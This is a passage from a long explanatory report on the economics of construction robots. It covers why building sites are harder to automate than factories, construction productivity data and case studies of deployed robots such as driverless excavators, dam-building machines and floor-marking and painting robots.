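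Agility plans to let Digit work among people by having it slow down or stop when someone comes too close. Digit already has a Category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting its power. This gives a robot time to reach a stable position, but it needs plenty of room. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so if a robot takes 1.5 seconds to detect someone and reach a stable position, that person covers 2.4 metres. A robot 1.75 metres tall could still fall on anyone within about 1.75 metres, so it would have to start stopping when the person was just over four metres away.

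In a busy workplace, people would come that close all the time. If this made the robots in the base case stand still for one minute in every ten, a human-equivalent hour would cost $61 instead of $55.

Some makers reduce the danger from falls by changing the robot. 1X, which aims to put legged humanoids into homes by the end of 2026, makes its robot light and springy so that a fall does less harm, but it still excludes families with young children from its tests. Other companies use wheels, which are cheaper than legs and keep the robot upright without power, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or cross rough ground.

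## Why is a building site harder to automate than a factory?

In a factory, the product comes to the robot, but a building stays where it is, so a construction robot has to travel to it, work out its own position, and bring tools and materials along. Workers from another trade may also have changed the room since the day before by putting up a wall or leaving a pallet in the doorway.

This makes set-up much more expensive per unit of work. In the base case, set-up costs $60,000, or 30 cents a part for a factory robot that handles 200,000 parts in its life. If a robot that hangs plasterboard (drywall, in American usage) needed only a tenth of that sum again in each new house, set-up would cost $6,000 a house. Builders who answered a 2024 survey by the US home builders' association spent an average of $13,962 per house on plasterboard, including materials (Lynch, 2025, *Cost of Constructing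 a Home-2024*). A site robot therefore has to do all or nearly all of its own set-up.

Builders also have far fewer units over which to spread costs. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans a year but build only about a million single-family homes, on plots that differ in slope, soil and shape (Potter 2025, *Labor Productivity in Construction*). Salar al Khafaji, whose company Monumental lays bricks with robots, estimates that 10% of its technology is specific to bricklaying and the other 90% is for operating a robot on a construction site (Wessling 2026, *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*).

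### One trade, task by task

Hanging plasterboard looks easy to automate because it is repetitive. Workers cover a frame of upright timbers, called studs, with sheets of about 1.2 by 2.4 metres, then fill the joints. The average house in Lynch's survey has 2,647 square feet (246 square metres) of floor. If its walls and ceilings have three and a half times that area, it needs about 290 sheets, which together weigh nearly six tonnes.

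| Task | What a worker does | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Takes sheets from a stack to each room, often upstairs | Strength to hold 20 kg away from its body, a way up the stairs, and a route through doors narrower than the sheet |
| Measuring | Finds the studs and measures the gap for the last sheet | Sensors that measure the frame as built, to within a few millimetres |
| Cutting | Scores the paper, snaps the sheet, and cuts holes for sockets and pipes | Control of the force on the knife, and the true position of every socket |
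| Fixing | Presses the sheet against the frame and drives about 30 screws | A lift or a second arm, and a screwdriver that stops just below the paper without tearing it |
| Checking | Looks and feels for loose edges, missed studs and torn paper | Cameras, a sense of touch, and a rule for what is good enough |
| Correcting other trades' errors | Planes down a bowed stud, adds missing timber, pushes back a cable | Other trades' tools, and the judgement to know when to call the electrician |

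Screwing plasterboard into place is the part of the job closest to factory work, and correcting errors is the furthest from it, because nobody can list in advance what the other trades will get wrong. Workers tend to check and correct as they go, so a robot that only drives screws still needs a person in the room. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* lists holding plasterboard among the tasks humanoids might help with in ten or more years. It mentions a Japanese humanoid that can install plasterboard by itself but has not been widely tested.

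Automating one task also saves, at most, the hours spent on that task. If fixing sheets takes 30% of the hours in a trade, even a robot that fixed them instantly would leave the other 70%, so the same crew could do at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much work. In most trades, workers spend much of the remaining time carrying materials. Al Khafaji says that building workers are moving materials "all the time", and two of Monumental's three robots only bring bricks and mortar to the third.

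### Tolerances, dirt and weather

Factories hold parts in clamps so that each one is where the robot expects it. Nobody can clamp a house, and small errors by successive trades add up. If n steps each add an independent error with a typical size of σ, the typical total error is

total error = σ × √n

If the floor, the frame, the individual stud and the robot's estimate of its own position are each typically 5 mm out, the total error is typically 10 mm. Where two sheets meet on a stud 38 mm wide, each has 19 mm of timber behind it. A 10 mm error leaves one sheet with 9 mm, which is too little because a screw should sit about 10 mm in from the edge of the sheet. A robot working from the digital plan would get many joints wrong, so it has to measure the real wall before fixing each sheet.

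Uneven ground adds to the difficulty. If a robot's base tilts by one degree, a tool 2.4 metres up moves about 42 mm sideways. The robot can correct for the tilt if it measures at the tool, but this takes time at every new position and lowers its relative speed.

The plan may not contain what the robot needs. Potter notes that subcontractors work from fairly sparse drawings and fill the gaps with informal standards and their own expertise. Romeo (2026) similarly writes in *Then Came the Robots*, an article in a magazine for electrical contractors, that inconsistent project data limits how reliable robots can be.

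Building sites are also messy. Plaster dust settles on a robot's camera lenses and gets into its joints, and hoses and offcuts lie across the floor. Network connections are often unreliable, according to McKinsey, and Monumental brings its own equipment for mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi links. Materials also vary between jobs. Monumental had trained its vision software on red and lighter-coloured bricks, and learned only a couple of weeks before one job that the bricks would be pitch black. The software couldn't recognise them, so the company had to retrain it.

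Outdoor robots also lose days to rain, wind and frost. If bad weather stops the base-case robot one day in five, it works 1,600 hours a year instead of 2,000, and a human-equivalent hour costs $62.50 instead of $55. This assumes the supervisor has other work to do on those days.

### A chain of small firms

Up to a dozen subcontractors may work on one site, and most can't start until another has finished. Electricians run cables before plasterboarders close the wall, and painters wait for both. If each of 12 firms independently has a 90% chance of finishing on time, all of them do so on only 28% of jobs. Al Khafaji says that when the bricks don't arrive, it doesn't matter how good the robots are. A person can sweep up or go to another job, but a robot with one skill sits idle. Speed also helps less than in a factory, because a robot that hangs plasterboard in half the time doesn't let the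 painters start earlier unless they happen to be free.

Building firms are often very small, which makes robots harder for them to justify. In the United States, two-fifths of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023, *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*). Four base-case robots cost $400,000 and do the work of two people, an unlikely purchase for a firm of four. If the firm buys only one robot and one person has to watch it, a human-equivalent hour costs $130.

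Contractors also have good reason to be cautious. Each task can affect every other part of a project, so changing one established process puts the rest at risk, Potter argues in a passage quoted by the trade publisher ConstructConnect. US Navy data suggest that construction projects are about ten times as likely to go over budget as under it, according to the blogger Donnelly's summary of Potter's work. Suppose a robot saves $3,000 on each of nine jobs, but on the tenth it holds up the site at a cost of $30,000. The contractor loses an average of $300 a job.

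Al Khafaji sees an advantage in this fragmentation. Main contractors don't tell subcontractors how to do their work, so Monumental bids as a subcontractor and brings robots instead of people. As with renting, small firms don't have to buy a machine. This is probably the most practical way around the problem of firm size, though Monumental still has to wait for bricks to be delivered.

### Codes, inspection and liability

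The United States has around 20,000 authorities that issue building permits, each with its own requirements. Many building codes are prescriptive, meaning they specify how to build something and not just how well it must perform. Model codes change only every three to five years, and states adopt the changes even later. According to Potter, some states still use the 2012 and 2015 versions, and tall buildings with heavy timber frames took over a decade to get into the model code.

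Manufacturers usually automate by redesigning the product so that a machine can assemble it, for example by replacing screws with clips, rather than by copying a worker's movements exactly. On a building, this redesign can require laboratory tests and years of lobbying to satisfy or change building codes, sometimes against opposition. Plumbers' unions, for instance, have lobbied against flexible plastic pipes, which are easier for non-plumbers to install. A robot that hangs standard plasterboard with standard screws should have little trouble with the codes. Robot makers therefore have a reason to imitate people, even though that is the harder engineering problem.

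Inspections also interrupt the work. An inspector normally has to see the wiring before anyone covers it, so even a fast robot can't wire and close a wall without stopping.

If a pipe that a robot fitted leaks inside a wall three years later, the subcontractor, the robot's owner and the software company may blame each other. RoboticsTomorrow's *Are Humanoid Robots Coming Soon to the Construction Industry?* (2025), an opinion piece by an investor, predicts that this uncertainty will raise insurance premiums at first and that clear safety records will lower them later. A robot with a faulty setting would repeat the same mistake in every room, while a tired worker makes only a few. But a robot can also photograph every joint before the wall is closed up, which would make it much easier to establish who was at fault.

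### The productivity record

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) found that value added per worker in U.S. construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is what firms earn minus what they pay for materials and services, here adjusted for inflation. In manufacturing, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

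The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on the inflation adjustment. From 1970, the official price index for construction rose 5.47% a year, while prices in the economy as a whole rose 3.37%. Over 50 years, that gap makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to overall prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. If the construction index overstates inflation, perhaps because it misses improvements in buildings, much of the decline isn't real.

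Goolsbee and Syverson counted houses to avoid needing a price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because houses got bigger, floor area per employee rose, but only by 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth across the economy. By Potter's figures, 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour to build in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now, although a modern house has more bathrooms and better insulation.

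Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated that official figures understate productivity growth by up to 0.5 percentage points a year because they overlook improvements in quality, according to the Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline*. Adding the full 0.5 points would make productivity roughly flat since 1987, with growth still nearly two points a year below that of the whole economy. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?* similarly corrects the trend for 1990 to 2024 from −1.0% to −0.3% a year. So measurement error probably explains most of the measured decline in recent decades, but not the failure to improve. More recently, the construction analyst Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update*, reports that the volume of US building work fell 4% in the first ten months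 of 2025 while jobs rose 0.5%.

Other rich countries have done a little better than the United States. Across 29 countries, mostly rich ones, construction productivity grew an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. Construction productivity fell in 16 of the 29. McKinsey estimates that it also grew 0.4% a year worldwide from 2000 to 2022, with most of the growth in emerging markets. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (2026) attributes about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996, in the United States and abroad, to falling productivity in the industry.

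The earlier history of building work suggests that it can be made more efficient. D'Amico and colleagues extended the count of homes per worker back to 1900 and found that it boomed between about 1935 and 1970, often growing faster than the number of cars per car worker. The largest builders of the 1960s put up thousands of houses on a single tract of land. D'Amico and colleagues blame the later decline partly on land-use rules that made large projects harder to approve, which kept firms small and gave them less reason to invest in technology. Consistent with this, Garcia and Molloy found the worst declines in places where permits take longest.

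Large, repetitive projects would suit robots too, because one set-up would serve hundreds of houses. Rules that favour small projects may therefore hold back robots as much as they held back earlier methods. But power tools, roof trusses and plasterboard all saved labour, and building costs still rose faster than inflation, so robots would have to do more than those did to change that.

### Moving the work into a factory

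Builders could avoid some of the difficulties of a building site by making walls, rooms or whole houses in a factory and only assembling them on site. In a factory, workers and machines stay dry, the floor is flat, and parts can arrive clamped in position. According to McKinsey, most automation in construction is already in factories, where it produces concrete and other prefabricated parts such as walls, floors and beams.

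Prefabrication nevertheless supplies only about 5% of new US homes, down from about a third at its peak between 1960 and 1970, according to Goldman Sachs. Potter explains that factory building adds its own costs. A prefabricated room needs extra structure to survive the journey and extra connectors to join it to its neighbours, and most of the space it takes up on the lorry is empty. A factory can therefore sell only within about a day's drive, which limits how many houses it can make and how much it saves through repetition. The site still needs foundations, drains and people to join the pieces together.

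A factory also needs steady demand, because it costs nearly as much to run at half capacity as at full capacity. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year. That is $20,000 a house if it builds 500 houses a year, and $40,000 if it builds 250. A conventional builder hires fewer subcontractors in a slump.

Katerra, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, was the most ambitious recent attempt to build housing in factories. It raised billions of dollars and went bankrupt in 2021. Lumafield's podcast episode *Why has manufacturing gotten dramatically cheaper for 200 years, and construction hasn't?* describes how Potter, who worked at Katerra, has since tried to work out why construction is so resistant to change. A company can fail for many reasons, so one bankruptcy doesn't prove the idea wrong, but any firm that tries it has to pay for transport and idle capacity.

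Reframe Systems, a US start-up, is trying robotic microfactories instead, which are meant to build entire homes. Wessling contrasts this with Monumental's approach of working on site. A small factory near its customers should have lower transport costs and need fewer orders to stay busy. But it spreads its set-up costs over less repeated work, so its robots have to switch cheaply between designs. Reframe will have to show, through the cost of its finished houses, that software can now handle that switching well enough.

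### How much could robots save?

Robots can save only the money that builders now spend on labour. Potter puts labour at about half of the cost of building a US home, and construction at about 60% of the sale price. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports a labour share of 40% across 365 retirement communities built by one contractor. Materials made up another 43% of the cost, and they are already about as cheap per kilogram as anything people make.

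The saving as a share of the house price is

saving = c × l × a × (1 − C/w)

where c is construction's share of the price, l is labour's share of construction cost, a is the share of that labour that robots take over, and C/w is the cost of robot work relative to human work. Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, a blog post about cheap robot labour, assumes an 80% cut in the whole wage bill. That gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%, which Vernon rounds to 25%.

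Less optimistic assumptions give a much smaller saving. If robots did half of the work at full human speed and cost $27.50 an hour, against $50 for a worker, the saving would be about 7% of the price. Vernon points out that robots could also lower the cost of materials and transport, which the formula leaves out. Faster building would also reduce interest, but financing is only 1.5% of the price in Lynch's survey.

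A robot for one trade can save only a little of the cost of a house. Plasterboard work is 3.3% of construction cost and wiring 6.4%, including materials. If both were free, the average house in the survey would be only about 6% cheaper. Permits, impact fees, and water and sewer charges together cost the builder $20,267, more than the plasterboard work. A robot that halved the labour of hanging plasterboard would still matter a great deal to a plasterboard subcontractor, but the buyer of the house would hardly notice the saving.

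Buyers may not get the full saving from cheaper construction. Potter and Syverson's *Building Costs and House Prices* (2025) found that building costs have never explained much of the variation in US house prices, and explain less now than they used to. Where land and permission to build are scarce, lower building costs may mostly raise the price of land.

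## What work do robots do on building sites today?

Robots dig, drive piles, mark floors, drill ceilings and paint walls on building sites. Each usually does only one of these jobs, and a person usually stays close by to move it, load it or help when it gets stuck. Al Khafaji, Monumental's founder, divides house building into preparing the ground, putting up the shell and finishing the inside. He told Wessling that robots have made the most progress in preparing the ground and the least in finishing, and that the industry is still mostly running small pilots.

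### Ten robots against human crews

Most figures for construction robots come from the companies that sell them. The main exception is a series of comparisons led by Stanford University. Graduate students, usually in pairs, spent nine weeks with a contractor and a robot company, and compared the robot's cost, speed, quality and safety with the usual method's on a real project. *A construction robot evaluation framework*, the Stanford thesis that sets out the method, covers 13 robots in eight countries. The largest round compared ten robots, eight of which are in the table.

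| Robot | Job | Usual method | With the robot | Cost with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivDot | Marking 600 survey points, Copenhagen | 57 hours | 5.5 hours | 84% lower |
| Exyn drone | Inspecting a warehouse roof, Lima | 8 hours | 20 minutes | 51% lower |
| Obayashi carts | Moving materials in an office building, Japan | 125 tonnes a day | 210 tonnes a day | 41% lower |
| Liftbot | Lifting scaffolding parts, United States | 10 workers | 4 workers | 33% lower |
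| TyBot | Tying reinforcing steel on a bridge, Louisiana | 6 workers | 2 workers | 29% lower |
| Canvas | Finishing plasterboard, California | 5 workers | 5 to 7 workers, twice as fast | 8% lower |
| Jaibot | Drilling ceilings, Arizona | 300 holes a day | 500 holes a day | 6% higher |
| SafeAI loader | Hauling material, Lima | Driver at 20 km/h | 11 km/h | 13% higher |

On average, the ten robots cut costs by 13%. Six were cheaper than the usual method and four were more expensive. One of those four, a $5,000 wearable frame that supports a worker's arms, raised costs by 73% and replaced nobody. Excluding it, the average saving is about 23%. The robots also cut the share of work that crews had to redo from about 10% to 5%. Jobs went 2.3 times as fast on average, but the median of 1.4 is more typical because one robot, CivDot, was about ten times as fast as a crew.

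These results probably overstate the robots' performance a little. The robot companies and contractors supplied the data, and several results are projections. In the Copenhagen project, for example, the students calculated times for 600 points, although the project needed only 267. Most of the robots also had a person beside them, so the savings came from speed or smaller crews rather than from one person running many machines.

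Chinese results are less favourable. *Cost Assessment Framework for Construction Robots* (2024), a study from Chongqing University, found that robots did not yet have a cost advantage over crews. Every robot that cost less was more than 2.9 times as efficient as the workers. Surveying and marking robots did best on cost, and decorating robots did worst. Well-planned groups of robots also beat the crews, partly because one machine could follow another without a gap.

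Under the cost formula, a robot with its own operator saves money only if it works fast enough to cover both the machine's cost and the operator's wage. At the base case's machine cost of $15 an hour, a robot 2.9 times as fast as a person breaks even at a wage of about $8 an hour, and one twice as fast breaks even at $15.

### Digging and piling

Bedrock Robotics started paid digging with nobody in the cab in mid-August 2026, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). The San Francisco company, whose founders include former engineers from the robotaxi firm Waymo, adds sensors and a computer to a standard excavator. Once a site manager has set the plan, a neural network works out how to move the machine's body, boom, arm and bucket. Each scoop changes the shape of the ground, so the system has to reinterpret the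 terrain as it digs.

Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists three sites: a water treatment plant in Nevada, an earthwork job of several million cubic yards in Texas, and a 1.2 million cubic yard (900,000 cubic metre) project with Zachry Construction. The machines clear earth, cut down high ground, fill low ground and make rough cuts for foundations. More precise digging is still to come. If a machine stops making progress, it alerts Bedrock's staff. Construction Dive reports that the excavators stop when a person or object comes too close and work only in approved conditions, which do not yet include night.

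Before that, the machines had dug for a year under human supervision. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that at one stage they had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards on the site of a future factory, loading trucks that people drove. That is about 5% of the Zachry job. So the excavators can do the task, but neither Oitzman nor Construction Dive reports how often they need help, how many of them one person looks after, or how fast they dig compared with an operator.

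Speed matters a great deal for a driverless excavator because the machine costs more than its driver. Suppose an excavator costs $100 an hour to own and fuel, and its operator another $50. A driverless one working at full speed saves $50 an hour, less the cost of sensors, software and remote help. At two-thirds of the operator's speed, an hour's digging takes an hour and a half, and the extra machine time costs as much as the operator did. Any trucks that have to wait add to the loss. Something like this happened with SafeAI's driverless loader in Lima, which ran slowly for safety, still had its own operator, and cost 13% more than a loader with a driver.

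Contractors already own or rent excavators, so the savings from a conversion kit have to cover only the cost of the kit. In August, Bedrock was still using only new excavators that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters, but it expected to start on its partners' machines by the end of the year. It says it can install a kit on a contractor's existing machine in a day.

Investors valued Bedrock Robotics at $4.1 billion when it raised $600 million in October, up from $1.75 billion in February (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). Its chief executive wants at least 100 machines in commercial use by 2027 (O'Shei, 2026, *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*). If each replaced a $50-an-hour operator for 2,000 hours a year, 100 machines would save contractors $10 million a year in wages. The valuation therefore makes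 sense only if Bedrock eventually runs thousands of machines, or if faster projects are worth much more to contractors than the wages saved.

Solar farms stand on thousands of steel piles. The RPD 35, made by another Californian company, Built Robotics, surveys the position of each pile, carries the piles, drives them and records the result. It is based on a Caterpillar excavator, carries up to 224 piles and weighs 65 tonnes fully loaded, according to Built Robotics' *Technical Specifications* (2026). When the company launched it, pv magazine (2023) reported an estimate of 300 piles a day with a crew of two, against about 100 for a conventional team. This is the company's own estimate, but the rival contractor Mortenson also reports a large saving, with its semi-automated pile drivers needing about half the usual workforce, according to PV Tech's *Mortenson deploys robotic pile distribution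 system to speed up solar project construction*.

A repeat customer is better evidence than either estimate. The solar builder Blattner had already used Built's robots on five projects when it signed a three-year agreement for dozens of them in September 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) and Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects* (2025). The robots will also survey, drill, dig trenches and move materials. Solar farms are often in remote places where workers are scarce, so Blattner may have wanted the robots even if they saved little money.

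### Dams that machines build

The most complete automation of any building work is probably at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, where the contractor Kajima has used driverless machines since 2019. The dam consists of layers of cemented sand and gravel. According to Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an entry for an industry award, a conveyor carries this material about 800 metres from the mixing plant to the dam, driverless trucks take it across the top, bulldozers spread it, and vibrating rollers press it down. The trucks drive mostly in reverse, which shortens their trips, and one controller runs up to seven of them.

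If a controller costs $50 an hour and supervises seven trucks, supervision adds about $7 to the hourly cost of each truck. Most building sites have a one-to-one ratio, and reaching seven to one depends on planning as well as on the trucks. 出石 and 浜本 explain in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* that a planner enters the area, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. The software then produces a detailed timetable, sends each machine its tasks in order and monitors them for delays and faults. Kajima has also controlled machines remotely from its test field in Odawara, south-west of Tokyo.

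The machines are standard bulldozers, rollers and trucks fitted with satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer, according to *A4CSEL*, a page from the dam's builders, the Kajima, Maeda and Takenaka Civil Engineering joint venture. The joint venture's site newsletter set out a plan for 23 of the machines to work at once, day and night.

A second Japanese system, Taisei's T-iCraft, does similar work on embankments. According to an award entry published by JCMA (2026), a Japanese construction machinery association, T-iCraft loaded, hauled and spread the fill on a real project with no one on the machines. It coordinated machines from other makers as well as Taisei's own. For safety, Taisei marked off a separate area for the machines, which would be much harder to do inside a building.

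Neither award entry includes a cost comparison with a human crew. Still, Kajima has used its machines on the same dam for several years and later added trucks to the system, so the machines evidently work reliably there.

### The shell

Monumental's bricklaying robot, Pisa, has two arms on small cranes. One places the bricks and the other squeezes out the mortar, while the company's two other robots, Petra and Panama, keep it supplied. All three share one wheeled or tracked platform design, which should make it cheaper for Monumental to add robots for other jobs, such as laying blocks. Monumental works as a subcontractor and sells finished brickwork, so it bears the cost of problems such as having to retrain its software for black bricks. Wessling doesn't report how many bricks Pisa lays in a day or what a wall costs, so it is impossible to say whether the robots are cheaper than bricklayers.

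Fortune (2019) reported that Hadrian X, a bricklaying robot from the Australian company FBR, could build the walls of a complete house in one day with bricks 12 times as large as ordinary ones. Each brick replaces 12, so the robot makes fewer movements, but a builder has to accept the larger bricks. The American machine SAM, in contrast, worked alongside bricklayers.

Reinforcing steel has a simpler geometry than brickwork. TyBot, from the American company Advanced Construction Robotics, travels along a frame above a bridge deck and ties the bars together where they cross, a job that otherwise keeps workers bent over all day. It rents for $3,600 a week. At the $100 hourly labour rate in the Stanford comparison, freeing four workers for an eight-hour day saves $3,200, so the savings would cover a week's rent in little more than a day.

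TyBot would have worked only one or two days a week on the Louisiana bridge, where the contractor allowed a week for each span. The robot needs a large, flat deck. In a Swiss data centre with columns and more complicated steel, it would have removed only 33% of the bending work, compared with 72% on the bridge.

Some of the clearest savings came from using robots to move materials. Liftbot, from the German company Kewazo, pulls scaffolding parts up a rail on the side of a building. It took 78% longer than a human chain to lift the same parts, but it could still save money because it needed four workers instead of ten.

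Obayashi's carts, which carry pallets around an office building and ride a special lift, were also slower than planned. The company had designed them to match its workers' speed, but they took 50% longer on site, mainly because of the time spent finding the materials. Obayashi then ran two carts day and night with an operator, and kept two workers on during the day. Together they moved 210 tonnes a day at $6.32 a tonne, compared with 125 tonnes at $10.60 for a crew of five. The lift cost another $12,000 per project, which the savings would cover in about 13 working days.

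### Marking floors and drilling ceilings

Before an interior wall goes up, workers mark its position on the floor with a measuring instrument and a chalk line. Floor-marking robots print the digital plan on the floor instead. Dusty, one of the best-known, worked five times as fast as a two-person crew in trials by the American contractor DPR, according to Built In's *Is the Construction Industry Ready to Embrace Robots?*.

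HP's SitePrint, which clearly beat a crew in the rental case BuildOps describes, did less well in an independent test. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) compared the robot with a crew, each marking out the same small room three times. The robot printed the layout in 23.5 minutes against the crew's 27, but took 15.5 minutes to set up against the crew's 8, so it was four minutes slower overall. If marking time scales with area and setup time stays fixed, the robot would catch up at about 20 square metres, a little over twice the size of the test room, so it should easily beat a crew on a large open floor.

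The robot also needed only one operator, while the manual method took two workers. HP charged 20 cents a square foot, or $19.74 for the room. If both workers stayed for the whole job, the robot saved about half an hour of labour, so it would have saved money only at wages above roughly $38 an hour. Two prints of the same plan differed by up to 6.35 mm, which equals the error the workers allowed themselves. Caputo and colleagues tested the robot in a controlled room and printed on paper, so they could not measure how much other trades' work would slow it down.

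Hilti's Jaibot drills the holes for the hangers that hold up pipes, ducts and cables. An operator drives it to each part of the floor by remote control. It then drills every hole in reach, marking each trade's holes with a different pattern. In the Stanford comparison, on a three-storey health centre, it halved the typical position error from 6.35 mm to 3.17 mm. It also took over a painful overhead job and sucked up the dust.

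The robot saved about 1,400 hours of labour, but using it still cost 6% more than drilling by hand because the project's workers cost only $30 an hour. It would have broken even if labour had cost roughly $32 an hour, and at $50 it would have been about a quarter cheaper than drilling by hand.

The strongest alternative to drilling with Jaibot may be for the contractor to set inserts before pouring the concrete. The robot would then drill only the 5% or so of holes that needed correcting. Both methods require a well-coordinated digital plan.

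### Finishing

Canvas, a Californian company, built a robot that sprays joint compound onto plasterboard and then sands it smooth. It maps the room with laser scanners and uses force sensors to keep an even pressure on the wall. It needed an operator's attention about 30% of the time. The robot finished the work twice as fast as a normal crew, partly because Canvas's method of applying the compound needed less drying time, and it kept nearly all of the heavy sanding dust away from workers.

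But the job was only 8% cheaper. Canvas still sent five to seven plasterers with its robots, about as many people as a normal crew, and wasted one and a half times as much material. The company's core technology went to Oshkosh, an American maker of trucks and lifting platforms, at the start of 2026. Oshkosh's platforms already lift workers to walls and ceilings, so it may be able to sell the robot as an add-on for machines that contractors already rent, much as Bedrock does with excavators.

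Painting robots have spread further. They spray large areas of wall, and the ones at a railway depot in Singapore reach up to six metres, so workers don't have to paint at height. Few companies make robots for other finishing jobs, such as hanging doors, fitting kitchens and laying floors.

### How many sites use robots? Singapore's count

Singapore is one of the few countries that count the building sites using robots, and its figures are the best measure of adoption. Ng (2026), in *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch*, reports that contractors there have used more than 25 types of robot on about 60 projects, up from almost none in 2022. That is about 5% of the larger projects, and most types have probably worked on only a few sites.

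Government demand explains part of the growth in Singapore. JTC, the state's industrial landlord, has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025. The Housing Board, which builds most of the country's homes, will have robots on 16 of the 31 housing projects it has put out to tender since 2025. The growth is therefore evidence that contractors can use robots when a client insists, but not that robots save money.

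The strongest evidence that robots save money comes from Seng Soon Huat, a painting subcontractor that began using them in 2025. One worker there runs three painting robots and does work that six people did before. Painting robots cost from S$80,000 to S$180,000 each. If they last five years and upkeep costs 10% of their price each year, as in the base case, three robots cost S$72,000 to S$162,000 a year. They replace five workers, so they save money if a painter costs the firm more than about S$1,200 to S$2,700 a month, including the levies, housing and transport that employers must cover for foreign workers.

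That assumes year-round work. If the robots work only half the year, the threshold doubles to between S$2,400 and S$5,400. The six-to-one figure comes from the firm's founder, and no one has published a measurement of it.

Other contractors are more cautious. Andy Lu, who chairs the technology committee of the local contractors' association, told the newspaper that firms hesitate to spend S$100,000 on a robot just to try it, because some robots are unproven. Government grants cover part of the price.

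Some robots on building sites also do work that people can't easily do. Robots gave a 10,000-square-metre waterfront stage a gentle, continuous slope so that rain drains away. In rail tunnels, machines have sprayed concrete onto the walls, and remote-controlled robots have broken up concrete while workers stood clear of the dust and vibration.

### Walking robots are still on trial

Walking robots on building sites mostly take pictures. Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, is testing a humanoid at the Tokyo site of what will be the country's tallest building. The robot patrols a set route with a camera at one metre a second, according to *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026). Shimizu says its humanoids will learn to paint by copying workers, but so far the test shows that a humanoid can walk around a site, not that it can do a trade's work.

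The British contractor McLaren is using Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot for similar work. With software from FieldAI, it uses the robot to photograph sites, compare them with the digital model and check progress, as Stanton (2026) reports in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*. In the Stanford comparison, Spot cost more than the usual method when a Swedish contractor needed to scan two cluttered floors only once, because a person had to walk the robot around first. Spot should save money when it repeats the same route many times, as McLaren can have it do to check progress. Kajima also began full-scale use of autonomous mobile robots on its sites in November, according to Hải Ninh (2026) in *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI*.

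All3, a London company, unveiled a four-legged robot called Mantis on 2 December 2026. Mantis is meant to carry up to 100 kg, about five sheets of plasterboard, and to reach four metres with a telescopic arm. It can change tools, so the same machine could lift, install and inspect parts. All3's software also designs buildings that robots can assemble, and a factory cuts the timber parts.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) reports that the first machines should start work in 2027 on All3's own projects in Germany, including small flats in Koblenz. The company claims savings of up to 50% in time and 30% in cost, but Mantis has not yet worked on a commercial site. Koblenz should be a fair test because All3 controls the design, the parts and the machine, so it has fewer other firms to blame for delays.

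### Which jobs came first

Contractors first adopted robots for jobs where the robot barely touches the building. A floor-marking robot only leaves ink, and a robot with a camera touches nothing except the floor. These machines avoid the problem of controlling force, and their mistakes are easy to correct before anyone builds on them. They also have the largest cost advantage, both in the Stanford comparisons and in China. Thibault (2026) writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines with repetitive jobs have had the most success for years, but that this is starting to change as the technology improves.

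Large machines are now attracting most of the money, including Bedrock's $600 million and the $200 million that SoftBank put into the Swiss company Gravis Robotics. Digging involves plenty of contact, but it doesn't require much precision, and al Khafaji says these heavy machines "are not precise". Satellite positioning works outdoors, and few other trades are on site when the ground is bare.

Japan's infrastructure ministry gives similar reasons for testing new technology on dams. Its *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集* cites the repetition of the same steps and the very large working area. Both reduce the set-up needed per unit of work. Solar farms also have large working areas and repetitive work, with each pile much like the last.

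Painting fits the pattern less well. It is among the most common jobs for robots in Singapore, although decorating robots had the worst costs in the Chinese study. Spraying a wall is technically easy because it needs little precision and no contact, but it saves money only where painters are expensive or a client insists on robots.

Plumbers and electricians have gained the least so far. Robots mark where their pipes and cables should go and drill the holes for the hangers, but people still do the rest by hand.

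## Which other physical jobs have robots taken on?

Outside construction, robots have spread furthest in jobs that consist mostly of moving things along a floor or a road. The IFR counts most of these machines as professional service robots (roughly, robots that do paid work other than manufacturing). Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500, or 47%, were for transport and logistics.

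The release gives no figure for construction. The fullest breakdown is for 2024, in the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025):

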